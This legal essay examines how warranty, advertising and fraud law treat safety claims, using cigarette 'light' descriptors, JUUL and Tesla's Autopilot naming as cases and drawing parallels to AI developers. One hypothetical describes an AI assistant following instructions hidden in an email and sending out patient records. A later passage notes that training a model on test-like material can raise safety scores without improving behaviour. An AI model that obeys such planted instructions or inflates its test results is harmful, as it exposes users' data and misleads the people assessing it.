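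Disclaimers work well against implied warranties and badly against express ones. The Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-316* gives the text of the relevant provision, Section 2-316, with notes on court decisions. A seller can usually exclude every implied warranty with a phrase like "as is", which might have defeated Denny's claim. If a disclaimer conflicts with an express warranty, a court must first try to read the two together. If it can't reasonably do so, the disclaimer has no effect. But if the parties have put their whole agreement in writing, the rules of evidence may keep out promises the seller made earlier.

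*Bell Sports, Inc. v. Yarusso* (2000), a Delaware Supreme Court case, shows that a general disclaimer may not protect a company from its own specific safety claims. Brian Yarusso went over the handlebars of his motorcycle on a dirt track, landed on his helmet and became quadriplegic. Bell wrote in the owner's manual that a helmet's main function is to reduce the harmful effects of a blow to the head. It also warned, in capital letters, that no helmet could protect against every foreseeable impact, and disclaimed all warranties except a limited one for repair or replacement. The jury found that Bell was not negligent but had breached an express or implied warranty, and awarded Yarusso $1,812,000. The court upheld the award and treated the disclaimer as ineffective against the manual's specific statements, according to LexPlug's *Bell Sports, Inc. v. Yarusso*. This reading was generous to Yarusso,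 because he injured his neck and Bell's statement was only about the head.

The hardest question for AI companies is whether they sell goods. Section 2-313 covers "goods" and assumes a buyer and a seller. In 1991 the Third Circuit held that software could be a good, comparing it to music, which becomes merchandise once it is on a disc. The comparison is weaker for a chatbot that runs on the developer's servers, because the customer never takes possession of anything. Courts have not settled whether such access is a good or a service. A free chatbot also has no buyer in the usual sense. Section 402B may suit a free user better, because it doesn't require the injured person to have bought the product. But that user would need to have suffered physical harm and to persuade a court that a chatbot is a "chattel" (movable property) and that its developer is in the business of selling it.

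### A sales page against its own terms

Suppose a dental practice pays a monthly fee for an AI assistant that reads its patient files. The vendor's sales page promises that the assistant "cannot leak your data". The practice ticks a box to accept the vendor's terms, which provide the service "as is", disclaim all warranties, express or implied, and state that they are the entire agreement. Someone later hides instructions in an email to the practice, and the assistant follows them and sends out patient records.

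The practice should have little trouble with the sentence itself, because "cannot leak your data" is a statement of fact that one leak disproves. The practice doesn't have to prove that the vendor was careless. By the reasoning in *Baxter*, the vendor could not defend itself by showing that no competitor had a more secure assistant.

The practice would also have to connect the sales page to its purchase. A saved copy of the page and an email from the owner mentioning the promise would probably be enough in most courts. If the practice's IT consultant had warned that any such assistant can leak, the vendor could argue that the practice never believed the claim. The patients almost certainly never saw the page, so under the Third Circuit's approach they would have no warranty claim of their own.

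If the court treats the assistant as goods, the disclaimer should remove the implied warranties but not the express one, because "cannot leak" contradicts a refusal to promise anything. The vendor's best defense is the entire-agreement clause, which it could use to keep the earlier sales page out of the case. Baxter's dealer escaped liability this way, because its purchase order excluded all warranties and stated that it was the whole contract. Ford could not use the order because it was not a party to it. The AI vendor wrote the advertising, as Ford did, but it is also a party to the contract, as the dealer was.

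The practice could respond by citing *Hillcrest Country Club v. N.D. Judds Co.*, a 1990 Nebraska decision in which the court refused to let a company attract a customer with a prominent promise and then deliberately take it back in fine print. Another court might rule against the practice, especially if the terms were short and clear. If the court decided that the assistant was a service, the practice could also lose the Code's protection against disclaimers and have to rely on ordinary contract law.

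The practice might not recover much money even if it won on the warranty. The Code lets sellers limit remedies separately from warranties, so a vendor that had capped its liability at a few months' fees might owe only that. Section 402B would not help, because a data leak is not physical harm. The practice might do better under its state's consumer protection law, if that law lets businesses sue, because a sales page can be deceptive even if it is not part of the contract.

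## Claims that imply safety without saying it: cigarettes and vaping

A company can avoid most warranty claims by never making a promise. Philip Morris put "Lights" in the name of Marlboro Lights and "lowered tar and nicotine" on the pack. Many smokers inferred that these cigarettes were safer than the company's others, so Philip Morris did not have to promise it. "Lights" is a descriptor, a word attached to a product that suggests a quality without asserting it. FTC staff treated "low tar" as a health claim as early as 1959, but the agency tolerated such words for decades, and Congress did not ban them until 2009.

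### From health claims to tar numbers

The FTC was already pursuing cigarette makers in the 1930s for advertising health benefits they could not prove, as the Illinois Supreme Court recounted in *Price v. Philip Morris, Inc.* (2005). In 1953 the presidents of five cigarette companies met to plan a response to public worry about smoking. They agreed that none of them would advertise its cigarettes as less risky than the others', and the public relations firm they hired wrote that nobody should claim a brand was less likely to cause "you-know-what". Any such claim would have reminded people that cigarettes were risky.

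In January 1954, the cigarette companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in newspapers across the country. According to the federal appeals court decision in *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (D.C. Circuit, 2009), the advertisement began more than forty years in which the companies presented the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open question.

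The agreement did not keep companies from advertising filters and low tar. The FTC's 1955 guidelines allowed them to claim low tar only if they had scientific proof that the claim was true and that the difference was significant. But each company tested in its own way, so nobody could compare the results. In December 1959 the FTC's staff announced that they would treat any claim of low or reduced tar as a health claim, and in 1960 the companies agreed to stop advertising tar levels.

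That policy lasted six years. In 1966, after the US Public Health Service reported strong evidence that less tar meant less harm, the FTC told manufacturers that they could state a cigarette's tar and nicotine in milligrams if they measured them by one standard method, the Cambridge Filter Method. But they could not add any claim, express or implied, that the cigarette reduced or eliminated health hazards.

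Companies soon began using words like "low" to describe tar levels. American Brands advertised cigarettes with about 20 milligrams of tar in a way that suggested they were low in tar, although the lowest brand on the market had 4. The FTC settled that case in 1971 with a consent order, an agreement that binds the company without a trial. Under the order, American Brands could use "low", "lower", "reduced" or similar words only next to a clear statement of the tar content in milligrams. The FTC itself called cigarettes with 15 milligrams or less "low tar" in its reports to Congress. The order and the FTC's own use of the term later helped Philip Morris in court.

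### What the smoking machine missed

The Cambridge method uses a machine that takes a two-second, 35-milliliter puff from a cigarette once a minute until it burns down to a set butt length. When the FTC adopted the test in 1967, the agency and the manufacturers knew that no machine could predict how much tar a particular person would inhale. The FTC accepted the inaccuracy because it wanted a consistent way to compare brands.

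Philip Morris introduced Marlboro Lights in 1971. Their tobacco contained no less tar or nicotine than the tobacco in regular cigarettes, but a different filter mixed air into the smoke, so testing machines collected less of both. People addicted to nicotine make up for the difference by covering the filter's ventilation holes with their fingers or lips, taking bigger and more frequent puffs, holding the smoke in longer, or smoking more cigarettes. Researchers call this compensation, and smokers mostly do it without noticing. Many people who switched to Lights therefore probably inhaled as much tar as before.

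A manufacturer could also design a cigarette that scored low on the tar test without reducing the smoker's intake much. In the early 1980s Brown & Williamson advertised its Barclay brand as having 1 milligram of tar. Its competitors complained that Barclay's filter had air channels that stayed open in the test machine but closed when a person smoked the cigarette. The FTC estimated the true figure at 3 to 7 milligrams. A federal appeals court agreed that the advertising was deceptive, although it found fault with the injunction on First Amendment grounds.

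Even an accurate test result could mislead. In the 1990s American Tobacco showed ten packs of Carltons beside one pack of a rival brand and claimed that the ten contained less tar. Machine ratings supported the claim, but the FTC charged that the advertisement was deceptive because smokers would not necessarily get less tar from the ten packs than from the one. The company settled in 1995.

Low-tar cigarettes had 2% of the market in 1967 and 40.9% by 1979. In 1992 three health charities asked the FTC to act against the terms "light" and "low tar", which they argued falsely implied greater safety. The FTC asked the National Cancer Institute to convene experts, who concluded in December 1994 that both the tar numbers and the terms were health claims. The experts recommended disclaimers but not a ban, and the FTC adopted neither measure.

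A 2001 National Cancer Institute review concluded that the evidence did not indicate any benefit to public health from fifty years of changes in cigarette design. The FTC withdrew its 1966 guidance in November 2008, after its approved test had supported light-cigarette advertising for four decades.

### The racketeering case

In 1999 the US government sued nine cigarette manufacturers and two trade groups, alleging that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. It sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed mainly at organized crime. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled against the defendants in August 2006. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease and that nicotine is addictive. She also found that they had marketed light brands as less harmful while knowing that these offered no meaningful reduction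 in risk. But she found that the government had not proved its claim that the companies deliberately held back feasible designs for less hazardous cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit affirmed most of her judgment in May 2009.

The FTC can act against a deceptive advertisement without proving intent to deceive, but a fraud case requires it. The manufacturers' own documents supplied evidence of that intent. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, the companies knew that smokers compensated and that low-tar cigarettes were therefore unlikely to be healthier. For a time they understood this better than public health officials did, yet they still promoted the cigarettes as "health reassurance" brands.

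The companies objected that Kessler had relied on the combined knowledge of entire corporations without finding that any particular employee intended fraud. The D.C. Circuit doubted that a court could combine employees' knowledge this way, but held that Kessler had other grounds for finding intent. A court may infer that an executive meant to deceive when the company's research repeatedly shows something, employees accept it in internal memos, and the executive then publicly denies it. The government doesn't have to prove that the executive read the memos.

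The companies also argued that scientists had reached no consensus on secondhand smoke until 1986, so earlier denials could not have been fraudulent. The court answered that the issue was what the companies knew, and their own research had pointed to the hazards since the 1970s.

The companies compared light cigarettes to low-fat cookies, arguing that everyone knows you can get fat by eating enough of the cookies and inhale a lot of tar by smoking enough lights. The judges rejected the comparison because people can tell when they eat more cookies, whereas smokers adjust their puffs subconsciously. The companies also claimed that "light" was literally true as shorthand for the official tar rating, but some lights had higher ratings than regular cigarettes that the same company sold under other brands.

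Cigarette companies argued that everyone already knew smoking was dangerous, so nobody would have believed their denials. The Third Circuit held in Rose Cipollone's case that a buyer's disbelief can defeat a warranty claim. The D.C. Circuit ruled that disbelief does not defeat a fraud claim, because the subject of the lie need only matter to a reasonable buyer.

### Nineteen years of corrections

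During the trial, the D.C. Circuit ruled that RICO authorizes only orders that prevent future violations, so Kessler could not make the companies surrender their profits. She also refused to order a national program to help smokers quit. The Supreme Court later limited the FTC's powers on similar reasoning in the *AMG* case.

In 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler banned every "express or implied health message or health descriptor" on any cigarette brand. The words at issue included "low tar", "light", "ultra light", "mild" and "natural". Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, objected that the ruling was "not supported by the law or the evidence presented at trial", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. In 2007 Kessler refused to exempt overseas sales, but the D.C. Circuit told her to exclude foreign marketing that has no substantial effect in the United States.

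Kessler left Liggett out of the order because she found it unlikely to commit fraud again. Liggett had admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put disclosures on its packs and helped the government against the other companies. Another reason was that it sold discount cigarettes with little advertising.

Kessler also ordered the other manufacturers to publish corrective statements on five subjects, including the lack of any significant health benefit from light cigarettes. The D.C. Circuit approved the order because telling smokers the truth would make it harder for the companies to mislead them in future. But the remedy could not look like punishment, and the parties disputed the wording for years. In 2017 the appeals court rejected the introductory sentences because they suggested past misconduct, as the trial court explained in *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2017).

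The newspaper and television advertisements ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. Statements on company websites and cigarette packs followed. The industry resisted signs in stores for 16 years, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*. About 200,000 stores had to display them from October 2023. Tobacco Reporter's *U.S. Tobacco Signage Requirements Expire* (2025) reported that retailers could take them down from July 1, 2025, almost nineteen years after Kessler's order. Many of the people who switched to Lights in the 1970s must have died before anyone made the companies correct the message.

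### Can a regulator's tolerance protect a seller?

Smokers also sued under state consumer protection laws, and the companies answered that the FTC had allowed the words. Two supreme courts considered this argument within three years of each other and gave nearly opposite accounts of the same FTC history.

In the Illinois case, Sharon Price and an estimated 1.14 million other smokers of Marlboro Lights and Cambridge Lights argued that the cigarettes they had paid for were not what the names suggested. They did not seek compensation for illness. A judge awarded them $10.1 billion, including punitive damages, fees and interest. The Illinois Supreme Court overturned the judgment in December 2005 because the state's consumer fraud law exempts conduct "specifically authorized" by laws that a regulator administers.

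Although the FTC had never adopted a rule approving "light", the Illinois judges found that its 1971 consent order with American Brands and its 1995 one with American Tobacco authorized the word. They reasoned that the FTC often regulates a whole industry by settling with one company, so the other companies could treat those terms as permission. The judges accepted that obeying FTC rules does not excuse every fraud, and that a company that secretly put 19 cigarettes in some packs would still be liable. But they thought "light" was different because the FTC had allowed that specific word.

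They also doubted that the words had deceived over a million people for decades, but they didn't decide the point. Some young smokers may have chosen Marlboro Lights because their friends smoked them. People who had never smoked anything stronger may have had no old habit to compensate for. These are fair doubts about how much each smoker lost, but they don't make the descriptor less misleading.

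In Maine, Stephanie Good and other longtime smokers brought a similar claim. Altria argued that federal law pre-empted the claim, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the company 5–4 in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008). Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that the federal cigarette-labeling law bars state rules based on smoking and health, while Maine's law imposed a general duty not to deceive. Justice Thomas, dissenting, thought this distinction was artificial, because a judgment for the smokers would in practice control how companies described the health effects of their cigarettes.

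As a fallback, Altria argued that the smokers' suit would obstruct the FTC's policy. Stevens replied that failing to enforce a law is "not the same as a policy of approval." The 1971 order only prohibited conduct, and it bound only American Brands. He added that it would be particularly inappropriate to treat the FTC's inaction as approval, because the companies had failed to disclose studies showing that the test understated what smokers inhaled.

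Stevens's reading of the 1971 order seems more logical to me, because an order to stop one company from misleading people is a strange source of permission for its competitors. But the Illinois judges had some basis for thinking the FTC tolerated the terms. In 1992 the agency had investigated "light" and "low tar" and concluded that they were not misleading if the machine results supported them.

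The two courts also answered different legal questions, one about an exemption in an Illinois statute and the other about federal pre-emption, so *Good* did not overrule *Price*.

The Illinois smokers tried to revive their judgment after the FTC withdrew its guidance. An appeals court reinstated it in 2014, but the Illinois Supreme Court struck it down again in November 2015 (Stempel, 2015, *Illinois Supreme Court Voids $10.1B Philip Morris 'Light' Verdict*). This time it ruled on procedural grounds, holding that a trial court could not undo a higher court's judgment under the statute the smokers had relied on (Reagan, *Quick takes on Wednesday's Illinois Supreme Court Civil opinions*). The smokers in *Good* had won only the right to try to prove deception, since the U.S. Supreme Court did not rule on whether "light" was misleading.

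### Permission before the claim

In 2009 Congress stopped relying on lawsuits after the fact and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over tobacco through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Section 911, which the act added to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, bars companies from selling a "modified risk" tobacco product without an FDA order. A product counts as modified risk if its label or advertising represents, explicitly or implicitly, that it is less harmful than another tobacco product, or that it contains less of a substance or none of it. It also counts if the company takes any other action directed at consumers that would reasonably lead them to believe the same thing. The section covers the words "light", "mild" and "low" by name, and companies have had to keep them off labels since June 2010.

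To make a reduced-risk claim, the company has to show that the product, as people actually use it, will significantly reduce harm to individual users, so results from a smoking machine are not enough. The company must also show that the product will benefit the health of the population as a whole, including people who don't use tobacco. A less harmful product could fail this second requirement if its advertising persuaded smokers to switch when they would otherwise have quit, or attracted teenagers who would never have smoked.

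The FDA authorized its first reduced-risk claim in October 2019, for General snus, a tobacco that users place under the lip. Its maker, Swedish Match, may advertise that using snus instead of cigarettes lowers the risk of six named diseases, including lung cancer and heart disease. The claim is qualified because it compares snus only with cigarettes, applies only to people who use snus instead of cigarettes, and lists the diseases for which the risk is lower.

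Tobacco companies argued that section 911 violated the First Amendment because it bars even true claims until the FDA approves them. The Sixth Circuit upheld the section in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States* (2012). It treated claims aimed at consumers as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly than political or scientific debate. The history of light cigarettes influenced the result because it suggested that disclaimers and later corrections come too late.

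In August 2015 the FDA applied section 911 to claims unrelated to tar, warning the makers of Natural American Spirit, Winston and Nat Sherman cigarettes about describing them as "natural" or "additive-free". These words may accurately describe the tobacco, but burning it produces carcinogens with or without additives. The maker of Natural American Spirit agreed in 2017 to drop both terms from its packs and advertising, but kept "Natural" in the brand name.

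### "Totally safe" in a school

The e-cigarette company JUUL is a cruder example. In July 2019 two New York high school students told a congressional subcommittee that a JUUL representative had spoken at their school, called the product "totally safe" and told students that the FDA was about to declare it "99% safer than cigarettes". The FDA sent the company a warning letter that September, *JUUL Labs, Inc* (2019).

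The letter also cited a message from JUUL's chief executive, which the company had emailed to a parent who complained that it sold its products to her child. He wrote that the device gave smokers satisfaction "without the combustion and the harm associated with it." The FDA treated the sentence as further evidence of an unauthorized reduced-risk claim, even though he did not use the word "safe".

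"Totally safe" is an absolute claim that a court could judge false in the ordinary way, but under Section 911 the FDA did not have to prove it false. The agency invited JUUL to respond with evidence that its statements did not convey lower risk. Evidence that JUUL really was less risky would not have helped without an FDA order. Healio's *FDA warns Juul about marketing practices* (2019) quotes Ned Sharpless, then the acting head of the FDA, as saying that the law applied wherever e-cigarettes fell on the scale of risk.

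The letter was an accusation, and its account of the school visit was based on testimony. FDA warning letters are not legally binding, and JUUL said it had ended its school programs the previous September, according to Medical Xpress (2019). In July 2025 the FDA authorized JUUL to sell its device with tobacco and menthol refills, but not to advertise the product as safer.

### What carries over to AI

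Like a cigarette maker, an AI developer usually knows more about its product's failures than anyone outside the company. Suppose its researchers repeatedly find that its chatbot gives dangerous advice in long conversations, managers accept the finding in internal memos, and an executive then tells parents that the problem does not exist. In the cigarette case, the D.C. Circuit allowed a court to infer fraud from a similar sequence. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew ChatGPT would cause harm, and if the case goes forward, the company's internal documents will probably matter more than its slogan.

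AI safety tests can also differ from real use, as smoking-machine tests did. A typical test sends a model a fixed set of prompts and counts the bad answers. Real users rephrase a question, keep asking, or talk for hours, and a model that does well on the test may do worse with them. If a developer trains a model on material that closely resembles the test, the score may improve more than the behavior does, much as Barclay's filter performed better in the machine than with smokers. The Carlton case suggests that publishing an accurate score is no defense if buyers reasonably take it as a prediction of what will happen to them.

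If a government agency had tested a developer's model, the developer might argue that the agency had accepted the word "safe". Under *Good*, the agency's silence would not count as approval. But in a state with an exemption like Illinois's, the developer might have a stronger argument if the regulator had let a competitor use similar words in a settlement.

Proving a safety claim false would take much more specific evidence for a chatbot than for a cigarette, because the harms are very different. Cigarettes injure people who use them as intended, and the Surgeon General had declared them a health hazard by 1964. No brand was safe, so a court did not have to ask which users or uses a brand was safe for. A chatbot helps many of its users, its failures vary with the person and the task, and a new model may be safer than the last one in some respects. The Illinois judges' doubts about causation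 would also be harder to overcome, because people choose a chatbot for many reasons besides safety.

No federal statute requires an AI developer to prove that its model is safer before advertising it that way, as section 911 requires of tobacco companies. For now, whoever challenges the claim mostly bears the burden of disproving it.

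## Product names that overstate safety: driver-assistance systems

Unlike the word "light", which any cigarette maker could use until Congress banned it, a brand name belongs to one company. That company may have spent years building up the name, and US courts are reluctant to take it away even when it misleads people. Tesla has sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", although the driver must watch the road the whole time. Regulators, injured people and customers have argued that the names themselves are false claims.

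### When a name is a claim

The Jacob Siegel Company sold overcoats called "Alpacuna" that contained alpaca, mohair, wool and cotton, but no vicuna, a rare and expensive fleece. The FTC found that the name alone led a substantial part of the public to think the coats contained vicuna, and ordered the company to stop using the name. The agency did not find that the company had ever explicitly claimed to use vicuna.

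In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court sent that order back because the FTC had not considered whether a few extra words would be enough to end the deception. By then the company's labels read "Alpacuna Coat—contains no vicuna". The justices reasoned that trade names are valuable business assets, so the FTC should not destroy one if a milder remedy would work. The choice of remedy still belongs mainly to the FTC, and a court will interfere only if the remedy has no reasonable relation to the deception. Choosing the name innocently or registering it as a trademark doesn't help the company.

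Added words can fix a product or company name that leaves something out, but they work badly when they contradict the name. In one earlier case, a firm that blended flour but did not grind it could keep "milling company" in its name if it added an explanation. But in *Federal Trade Commission v. Algoma Lumber Co.* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court let the FTC strike "white" from "California white pine" because the tree was botanically a yellow pine. In 1964, a federal appeals court upheld an FTC order against the name "Six Month Floor Wax" for a wax that did not last six months, because any honest qualifier would have contradicted the name.

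Under the Lanham Act, the government must refuse to register a deceptive trademark. Examiners follow a test from *In re Budge Manufacturing Co.* (1988), which concerned "Lovee Lamb" car seat covers made of synthetic fiber. They ask whether the name misdescribes the goods, whether buyers are likely to believe the misdescription, and whether it is likely to affect their decision to buy. If all three are true, the company can never register the name. If buyers would believe the misdescription but it wouldn't affect their decision, the mark is only "deceptively misdescriptive", and the company can register it once the public associates it with that seller.

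This protects buyers only weakly, because a company may keep using a name it cannot register. The FTC's rule matters more, and it would also apply to an AI company with "safe" in its name.

### What drivers take "Autopilot" to mean

Engineers grade driving automation by levels. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the car's speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. Systems monitor the road themselves only from Level 3 up, and at Level 3 a person must still stand by, according to *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US insurers.

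In 2018 the Institute ran a nationally representative telephone survey of 2,005 drivers (Teoh 2020, *What's in a name?*). Interviewers read out the names of Level 2 systems then on sale, without naming the car brands or explaining what the systems did, and asked which behaviors would be safe while the system was running. Each driver answered questions about two of the five names, chosen at random, according to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get 'Confused' by Vehicle Automation Technology*.

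Forty-eight percent of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other systems. Six percent thought they could safely nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the others.

Each name drew about 800 answers, for a margin of error of roughly 3.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a 15-point gap. The other names also serve as a control, because some people will think hands-free driving is safe with any such system, whatever its name. Only the excess counts against "Autopilot", and it is at least 15 points, about the same as the 15.3% of tire buyers whom Firestone's slogan misled.

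The survey is limited because respondents had only a name to go on, while a real buyer also sees a website, a salesperson and a test drive. Tesla complained that the sample did not represent its owners. Names can also understate what a system does. Autoblog (2019) pointed out that only 27% of respondents thought it safe to let go of the wheel with Cadillac's Super Cruise, which is a hands-free system.

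The Institute later surveyed about 600 owners who regularly used such systems, roughly 200 each from Cadillac, Nissan/Infiniti and Tesla. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that 42% of the Tesla owners were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving, compared with 53% of the Cadillac owners and 12% of the Nissan and Infiniti owners. This answers Tesla's complaint about the sample, since experienced owners also overestimated Autopilot. But it also weakens the case against the name, because the share was even higher among Cadillac owners, whose system has the less suggestive name "Super Cruise". Drivers may overestimate a system simply because it steers smoothly for an hour.

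### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state, so it can threaten a carmaker's sales as well as its advertising. It first accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022 and amended its complaint in November 2023. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and to a sentence on Tesla's website that promised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat." It argued that the cars could not drive themselves when Tesla published those words and still could not. The agency asked to have Tesla's licenses suspended or revoked, according to Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*.

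Tesla replied that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 (Electrek, 2026). The cigarette companies had tried a similar argument, and the U.S. Supreme Court said that an agency's failure to enforce a law is not approval. Tesla has a fair complaint that it built a brand for years while its regulator said nothing, but the delay also gave it years of extra sales under those names.

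Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case in July 2025 and ruled against Tesla that November. Cox wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of deliberately using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and sales licenses for 30 days. The DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but reduced the penalty, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing license and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the agency would suspend its sales license.

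By then Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and the DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (February 17, 2026) that it would not impose a suspension. The agency was applying state law, but the result looks much like the line in the *Siegel* case, since Tesla kept one name by adding a word and gave up the other.

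It is odd that "Autopilot" was the name dropped, because "Full Self-Driving" is the bolder claim. "(Supervised)" comes close to contradicting it, since a car that fully drives itself shouldn't need a supervisor. "Autopilot" is at least arguable. Tesla has long pointed out that it borrowed the word from aviation, where pilots remain responsible for the plane while an autopilot flies it. But the DMV had to judge what the word means to the drivers who buy the cars.

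In a complaint dated February 13, 2026, Tesla asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser, as Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla also argues that the DMV lacked proof of how consumers understood the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The FTC would not need proof of actual confusion. If the California court wants evidence about consumers, the Insurance Institute's survey would be an obvious source.

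### Manuals and on-screen warnings

Tesla's main defense is that it tells drivers the truth. Its manual tells them to keep their hands on the wheel. The car displays a reminder when the driver switches Autopilot on and sounds an alert if it detects no hands on the wheel for too long. The Institute's president agreed that the manual was clear but said the message had not reached everybody (Lahucik, 2019, *Tesla's Autopilot Found Most Likely to Confuse Drivers on Safety*).

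Drivers see those warnings after paying for the car, so the warnings don't help someone who bought it because of its name. They could still prevent a crash, which makes them a better defense in an injury case than in a case about the purchase.

Warnings to drivers helped Tesla win a jury trial in Los Angeles in April 2023. Justine Hsu claimed that Autopilot had steered her Model S into a curb. Jurors told Reuters after the verdict that the company had warned drivers that the system could not drive the car by itself.

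In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars after the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, concluded that Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it also criticized the name "Autopilot", writing that it could lead drivers to trust the system too much and that competitors tended to use cautious words such as "assist".

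### The Miami verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-intersection at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

Angulo and Benavides's family sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found McGee, who had already settled, 67% at fault and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to roughly $243 million.

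The jury had to decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its dangers, not whether Tesla's advertising was false. The marketing was evidence on those questions. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't built for while its chief executive, Elon Musk, exaggerated what it could do. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake. The jury did not explain its verdict, so nobody can tell how much the marketing contributed to the $243 million award. The size of the punitive award suggests that the jurors blamed Tesla for more than a design error.

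Tesla's account of the crash has some merit. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, and he accepted responsibility for taking his eyes off the road. Tesla also argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have avoided the crash. The jury could accept all of this and still find that McGee took the risk partly because of what he believed about the car. New York's highest court had followed similar reasoning in *Denny*, where Ford's marketing of the Bronco II counted against its defense of the design.

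Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict, which leaves the question to the Eleventh Circuit. Settlements may give other juries fewer chances to consider the marketing. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over an Autopilot crash involving a fire truck just before the jury could decide it (Carscoops, 2026, *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case*).

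### Buyers who want their money back

In California, Tesla customers who were never in a crash allege that the company misled them by claiming on its website that every car sold since October 2016 had the hardware needed for full self-driving. They say they paid extra for software that doesn't work, which Tesla denies. Judge Rita Lin allowed them to sue as a class in 2025, because thousands of buyers had probably seen the claim.

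The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, threw out that order on October 16, 2026. The three judges thought there were too many individual questions about what each buyer had seen before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not rule on whether the claim was false, and the case continues. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the buyers have asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider.

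The ruling matters in practice because few people will hire a lawyer to recover the price of one software package. It might also make product names more attractive to class-action lawyers than slogans or web pages, because almost everyone who pays for "Full Self-Driving" has seen the name, while a court can doubt whether a buyer read a sentence on a website.

### "Lowest probability of injury"

Tesla's use of statistics has also caused it trouble. In October 2018 it announced that its Model 3 had the "lowest probability of injury" of any car NHTSA had ever tested. The agency's chief counsel told Tesla to stop making the comparison and referred the matter to the FTC.

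Tesla had taken its figures from NHTSA's own crash tests. The objection was that the frontal test cannot be used to rank all cars. NHTSA drives each car into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour, which simulates a head-on crash with a vehicle of the same weight. When vehicles of different weights collide, the lighter one has the larger change in speed, and that change largely determines how badly people are hurt.

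Suppose a 3,800-pound car and a 5,000-pound SUV meet head-on, each traveling at 35 miles per hour, and lock together. Their closing speed is 70 miles per hour, and each vehicle's share of the change depends on the other's weight:

- car: 70 × 5,000 / 8,800 ≈ 40 miles per hour
- SUV: 70 × 3,800 / 8,800 ≈ 30 miles per hour

In the barrier test, the car and the SUV would both have stopped from 35 mph. A car can therefore score higher than a heavier SUV in the test but protect its driver less well when the two collide. NHTSA tells people to compare frontal ratings only between vehicles of similar weight, and it does not rank cars within its top rating, five stars.

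Tesla's lawyers replied that its statement was neither untrue nor misleading because the numbers came from the government. American Tobacco could have defended its claim about ten packs of Carltons in the same way. Both measurements were accurate, but the problem was what each company invited buyers to conclude from them.

Tesla's published crash rates raise a similar problem. For the second quarter of 2025, it reported one crash for every 6.69 million miles driven with Autopilot on, against a US average of one for about every 702,000 miles. But people mostly use Autopilot on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. If drivers crashed once every 500,000 miles in town and once every 2 million miles on highways, and drove half their miles on each, they would average one crash every 800,000 miles. A device that did nothing would then seem to make driving 2.5 times safer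 if people used it only on highways. Tesla also counts only crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national figure includes milder ones.

None of this proves that Autopilot is dangerous, and the system may well prevent some crashes. But the comparison cannot show how many, so it is poor support for a name or a slogan.

### Reserving the words

American law mostly attacks a name after people have bought the product. Other governments have more often stepped in before the sale.

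In July 2020 a Munich court barred Tesla from advertising "Autopilot inclusive" and "full potential for autonomous driving" in Germany, in a case brought by an association that fights unfair competition. The court reasoned that these phrases would lead an average buyer to expect a car that could drive without human help. Tesla appealed, and years later it was still selling cars with "Autopilot" in Germany. According to InsideEVs, Tesla has defeated similar allegations in some countries but lost in China.

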